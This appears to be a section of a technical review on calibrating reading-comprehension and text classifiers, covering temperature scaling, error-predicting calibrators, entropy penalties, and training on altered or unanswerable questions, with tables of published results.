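A remedy for confident errors can lower a model's confidence in all its answers or mainly in its wrong ones. Both can improve calibration, but only the second makes it easier to separate errors from right answers with a filter. Nobody appears to have tried any of these remedies on the 2021 models, so the evidence comes from other models and other kinds of unfamiliar text.

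### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy leaves the trained model alone and divides all of its scores by one constant, the temperature $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of candidate $k$. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's output. They also show that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores guaranteed to leave the model's choices unchanged.

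A researcher sets the temperature by finding the value of $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled questions the model has not trained on. Suppose each question has two candidate answers, the model always scores its choice 4 points above the other, and 80% of its choices are right. Its confidence is 0.98 on every answer. The loss is lowest when confidence is 0.8, which requires a lead of 1.39 points, so the fitted temperature is 4 divided by 1.39, or about 2.9. This temperature calibrates the model, but it lowers confidence by the same amount on right and wrong answers.

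Even if the leads vary, changing the temperature doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. With two candidates, a lead of $d$ and a temperature of $T$, confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, so the answer with the larger lead has the higher confidence at every temperature. A filter with a suitably adjusted threshold would accept exactly the same answers as before.

With more candidates, as in reading comprehension, temperature can slightly change the order of answers by confidence. For example, if one answer leads a single rival by 2 points and another leads ten rivals by 5 points each, the first has a confidence of 0.88 and the second 0.94. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.73 and the second to 0.55, because ten rivals together gain more probability than one. Such changes depend on the number of close candidates and may help or harm the ranking.

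The fit can also go wrong if the set of labelled questions is too small. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model happens to answer all of them correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so scaling makes the model more confident. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this.

A more serious problem for perturbed text is that temperature scaling assumes the labelled questions resemble the ones the model will face, as Guo and colleagues state. The clean-trained BERT model in the 2021 study got about 84% of questions right on clean passages and 62% on passages with look-alike characters. If its chosen answer had always led by 4 points, the right temperature would have been 2.4 for clean text and 8.2 for altered text. Using the clean temperature on altered text would give a confidence of 0.84, which is 22 percentage points too high. In reality, the leads probably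 shrink on altered text, which would reduce the mismatch by an unknown amount.

No single temperature can correct the miscalibration Kamath and colleagues found in their BERT model, because its confidence would have to rise on SQuAD and fall on unfamiliar datasets. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar datasets. The underconfidence on SQuAD came from the scoring, since each training question has one annotated answer but the test accepts several. When the researchers accepted only one answer per question, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD and still overconfident elsewhere. They connect this with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of classifiers under changed data, in which good calibration on familiar data did not carry over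 to unfamiliar data.

One way to adjust calibration for new data is to corrupt some of the labelled data deliberately. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) estimates how far new data has moved from the training data by comparing the model's outputs on the new data with its outputs on the corrupted examples. It then adjusts the calibration to match, and reports good results on types of corruption it had not used. A similar system for reading comprehension could choose a higher temperature for a batch of passages full of look-alikes than for a clean one, but within each batch it would still lower confidence in right and wrong answers together.

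### A second model that predicts errors

Kamath and colleagues' calibrator can reorder the answers, because it uses more than the model's top probability. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on questions from SQuAD and an additional dataset, which was always different from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test.

The table shows the percentage of questions the system could answer at two levels of accuracy. For the third row, the researchers used the additional dataset to train the question-answering model instead of the calibrator. The last row adds information from running the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off.

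| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Top probability, main model also trained on the additional dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the additional dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| The same calibrator with 30 runs per question | 60.0 | 35.0 |

The calibrator separates right answers from wrong ones better than the top probability does, but part of its advantage may come from detecting which dataset a question belongs to. Passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, and the model is less accurate on the unfamiliar datasets. Without passage length as an input, the calibrator could answer only 51.7% of questions at 80% accuracy. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, it had almost no advantage.

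This limits how much a calibrator could help on the 2021 data. Replacing letters with look-alikes does not change a passage's length, so the calibrator would need another clue, such as the number of unusual characters. Wu, Arendt and Volkova also tested their models only on fully altered passages, where recognising the alteration would not help to rank the answers. A calibrator would probably be more useful in a system that receives both clean and altered passages.

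Kamath and colleagues also tried giving the system examples from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions. Training the main model on these examples and using its top probability as the confidence score worked better than the calibrator, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4 compared with 17.9 (lower is better). Perturbed training is a similar case, because the developer knows the alteration in advance. A calibrator is a better use of examples when the developer can only guess what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive.

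Some of the calibrator's most confident mistakes came from correct answers being marked wrong. The researchers examined 100 of these mistakes for each of two pairs of datasets. In one pair, 62% of the answers were valid alternatives or differed from the expected span only at its edges, compared with 34% in the other. A calibrator trained on such labels partly learns to predict how an annotator would mark an answer rather than whether it is right.

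### Language models that answer from retrieved passages

Current systems often search a large collection for passages and then have a language model answer from them. They can err by retrieving an irrelevant passage or misreading a relevant one, so the confidence score has to cover both steps. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale (2022)* explains that ordinary methods have difficulty with this because the search makes a hard choice of passages, which gradients cannot pass through. The study replaces that choice with a sampling step, which lets researchers calibrate search and answering together with a method such as Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling.

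Researchers still use temperature scaling for large language models, whose calibration can deteriorate after pretraining. Mattei and Loureiro name step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning as causes of this deterioration. Researchers fit the temperature to labelled data, much as they would for a classifier. Users adjust a different temperature setting to make a model's writing more or less varied, and that setting is not fitted to labelled data.

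A temperature fitted to clean text may be wrong for altered text, and one fitted to questions with relevant passages may be wrong when the passages are irrelevant. Isotonic regression is more flexible than a single constant, but it barely improved the ranking of answers in the 2025 research assistant that works from retrieved documents.

### Penalties during training

A researcher can instead change the training loss. The simplest change adds a penalty when the model concentrates its output probabilities on few candidates. The penalty applies to every training example, so it also lowers confidence where high confidence is justified.

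Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied the same kind of penalty, written as a reward for entropy, only to questions that no longer made sense. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as a SQuAD model kept its answer. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words were enough to keep the answer. People scored an F1 of 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the complete ones.

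The researchers then trained the model further on complete questions $x$ and shortened questions $\tilde{x}$, to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term of the training objective rewards high probability on the right answer to a complete question. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.001$, rewards high entropy in the model's predictions on a shortened question. With this training, accuracy on complete questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. Questions could now be shortened to 5.0 words on average without changing the model's answer, and people's F1 score on the shortened questions rose to 52. The shortest version of the Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?", with confidence 0.52.

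Feng and colleagues found that training on shortened questions helped only when those questions had exposed the model's unjustified confidence. Training on questions cut to the same length by removing words at random brought no improvement. The researchers also argue that temperature scaling would not solve the problem, since it fits the confidence scores as a whole and not the scores on particular inputs.

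The method therefore distinguishes between kinds of input, but a filter needs to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not report the model's confidence in its wrong answers to complete questions, and a model can learn to be unsure about fragments while staying confident in its other errors. In later experiments, Shinoda and colleagues also rewarded reading-comprehension models for uncertainty on badly damaged inputs, but this did not improve performance on unfamiliar data.

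### Searching for examples that deserve uncertainty

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for training text classifiers that automatically makes two altered versions of each training text by changing the vectors that represent its words.

The first version moves the vectors very slightly towards another text and mixes the two texts' labels 90 to 10. If a sports article moves towards one about computing, the model learns to give "sports" a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The second version takes a step ten times larger in the direction that most increases the loss, and rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over all the labels.

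The second step of Kong and colleagues' method uses the same kind of search as adversarial training, but treats the altered examples as unfamiliar inputs on which the model should be less confident. Adversarial training keeps the original label on an altered example, so the model learns to be as confident as it was before the change.

They compared their method with others on BERT classifiers, measuring both the expected calibration error (ECE) and how well low confidence identifies errors. For the second measure, they flagged every answer below a confidence threshold as a likely error, computed the F1 score of the flags and averaged it over 50 thresholds up to 0.5. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for newsgroup posts (20NG), scientific abstracts (WOS) and questions posted to Yahoo. "Virtual adversarial" training rewards a model for keeping its output stable under small worst-case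 changes.

| Method | ECE, 20NG | ECE, WOS | ECE, Yahoo | Error detection, 20NG | Error detection, WOS | Error detection, Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 11.6 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 8.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 23.8 | 12.7 |
| Penalty on all confident outputs | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| Virtual adversarial | 11.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
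| Kong and colleagues' method | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 30.8 | 17.9 |

Kong and colleagues' method had the best detection score on all three, with almost no change in accuracy. But the score rises when errors move below a confidence of 0.5, and lowering confidence on every answer can also achieve that. Temperature scaling doubled the score on 20NG while barely changing how the answers ranked by confidence. The WOS results are better evidence that the method separates errors from correct answers, because it had nearly the same ECE as the general penalty but their detection scores were 30.8 and 25.1, respectively. AUROC would have tested this separation directly, but the researchers rejected it because a model can get a perfect AUROC while being highly confident in its errors.

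Of the methods in the table, virtual adversarial training is the most similar to training on perturbed text that keeps its label. It left ECE almost unchanged on two of the three datasets. Ordinary adversarial training also had a small effect on Raina and colleagues' text classifiers.

When the second step was too small, the altered examples stayed close to real text and the model became underconfident. A reading-comprehension model could also become underconfident if it learned to be unsure about look-alike characters, since people can still read those passages and most of the model's answers to them can be right.

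Wu and Xu (2023), in *Trustworthy machine reading comprehension with conditional adversarial calibration*, build the error predictor into the reading-comprehension model. One part selects the answer, another predicts whether that answer is right, and the two are trained together. An extra loss term penalizes high ECE. The title uses "adversarial" in yet another sense, for training against a domain discriminator. This part of the network is trained to identify which dataset an example comes from, while the rest learns representations that carry over between datasets. Wu and Xu tested the system on SQuAD, Natural Questions and NewsQA, and report reliable predictions when the test data differs from the training data. Because the error predictor estimates correctness separately, it can in principle rank answers differently from the span probabilities, as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator does.

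### Alterations that change the answer

Perturbed training teaches a model to keep its answer when the text changes, but some changes should alter the answer or remove it. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested whether models ignore such changes. Their BERT model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so it could reply that a passage contains no answer.

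One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

They searched for such cases by replacing names in a question with others of the same type, and counted a success only if the model repeated its answer with a higher probability than before. Their largest search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that the model had tried to answer. Of 100 successes checked, 84% were well-formed questions that the original answer no longer fitted. The model had also been less accurate on the vulnerable questions before the names were replaced.

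As a remedy, the researchers added altered questions to the training data and labelled them "no answer". To alter the questions, they either replaced names at random or searched for replacements that misled the current model. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training | Successful attacks | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
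| Ordinary | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random replacements | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With searched replacements | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random replacements prevented more attacks than searched ones, but F1 on answerable questions fell by five points. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model replying "no answer" more often to any question. The searched replacements halved the number of successful attacks and lowered F1 by less than one point, which looks more like a real ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The benefit extended to names not used in training. With a new set of names, attacks succeeded on 51.7% of questions for the ordinary model and 20.7% after training with random replacements.

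The loss function explains why these examples can teach a model to withhold an answer and the 2021 study's examples cannot. Suppose a model ignores the name in the question and gives "San Mateo" the same probability $p$ in both versions, with the rest on "no answer". If an alteration keeps the answer, "San Mateo" is the target both times and the total loss is $-2\ln p$. It is lowest when $p$ is 1, so training rewards complete confidence. If the alteration removes the answer, the total loss is

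$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

This reaches its minimum of 1.39 when $p$ is 0.5. To reduce it further, the model has to use the name, giving "San Mateo" a high probability for Fort Caroline and a low one for Robert Oppenheimer.

Training on altered passages that keep their original answers can still teach a model to divide probability between two spans, because cross-entropy penalises confident wrong choices. But it never includes an example where every span is labelled wrong. The 2021 study kept the original answers as targets even where replaced words had changed a passage's meaning. If the change affected the sentence that supported the answer, training rewarded the model for giving an answer the passage no longer supported.

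Detecting that a passage contains no answer is also different from detecting that a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Kamath and colleagues trained their question-answering model on the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions and found that this barely helped filter out wrong answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 18.5 to 18.4 with the calibrator and rose from 20.5 to 20.8 with the top probability. Low confidence also identified unanswerable questions poorly. The best threshold on the calibrator's score gave 54% correct responses, compared with 49% for always replying "no answer".

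Training with "no answer" labels does not solve the errors that remained after training on look-alike characters, because those passages still contained the answers. An error predictor trained on the model's own right and wrong answers addresses the problem more directly. Examples in which the edit changes the answer are better suited to replaced words, provided that someone first checks which questions the altered passages can still answer.
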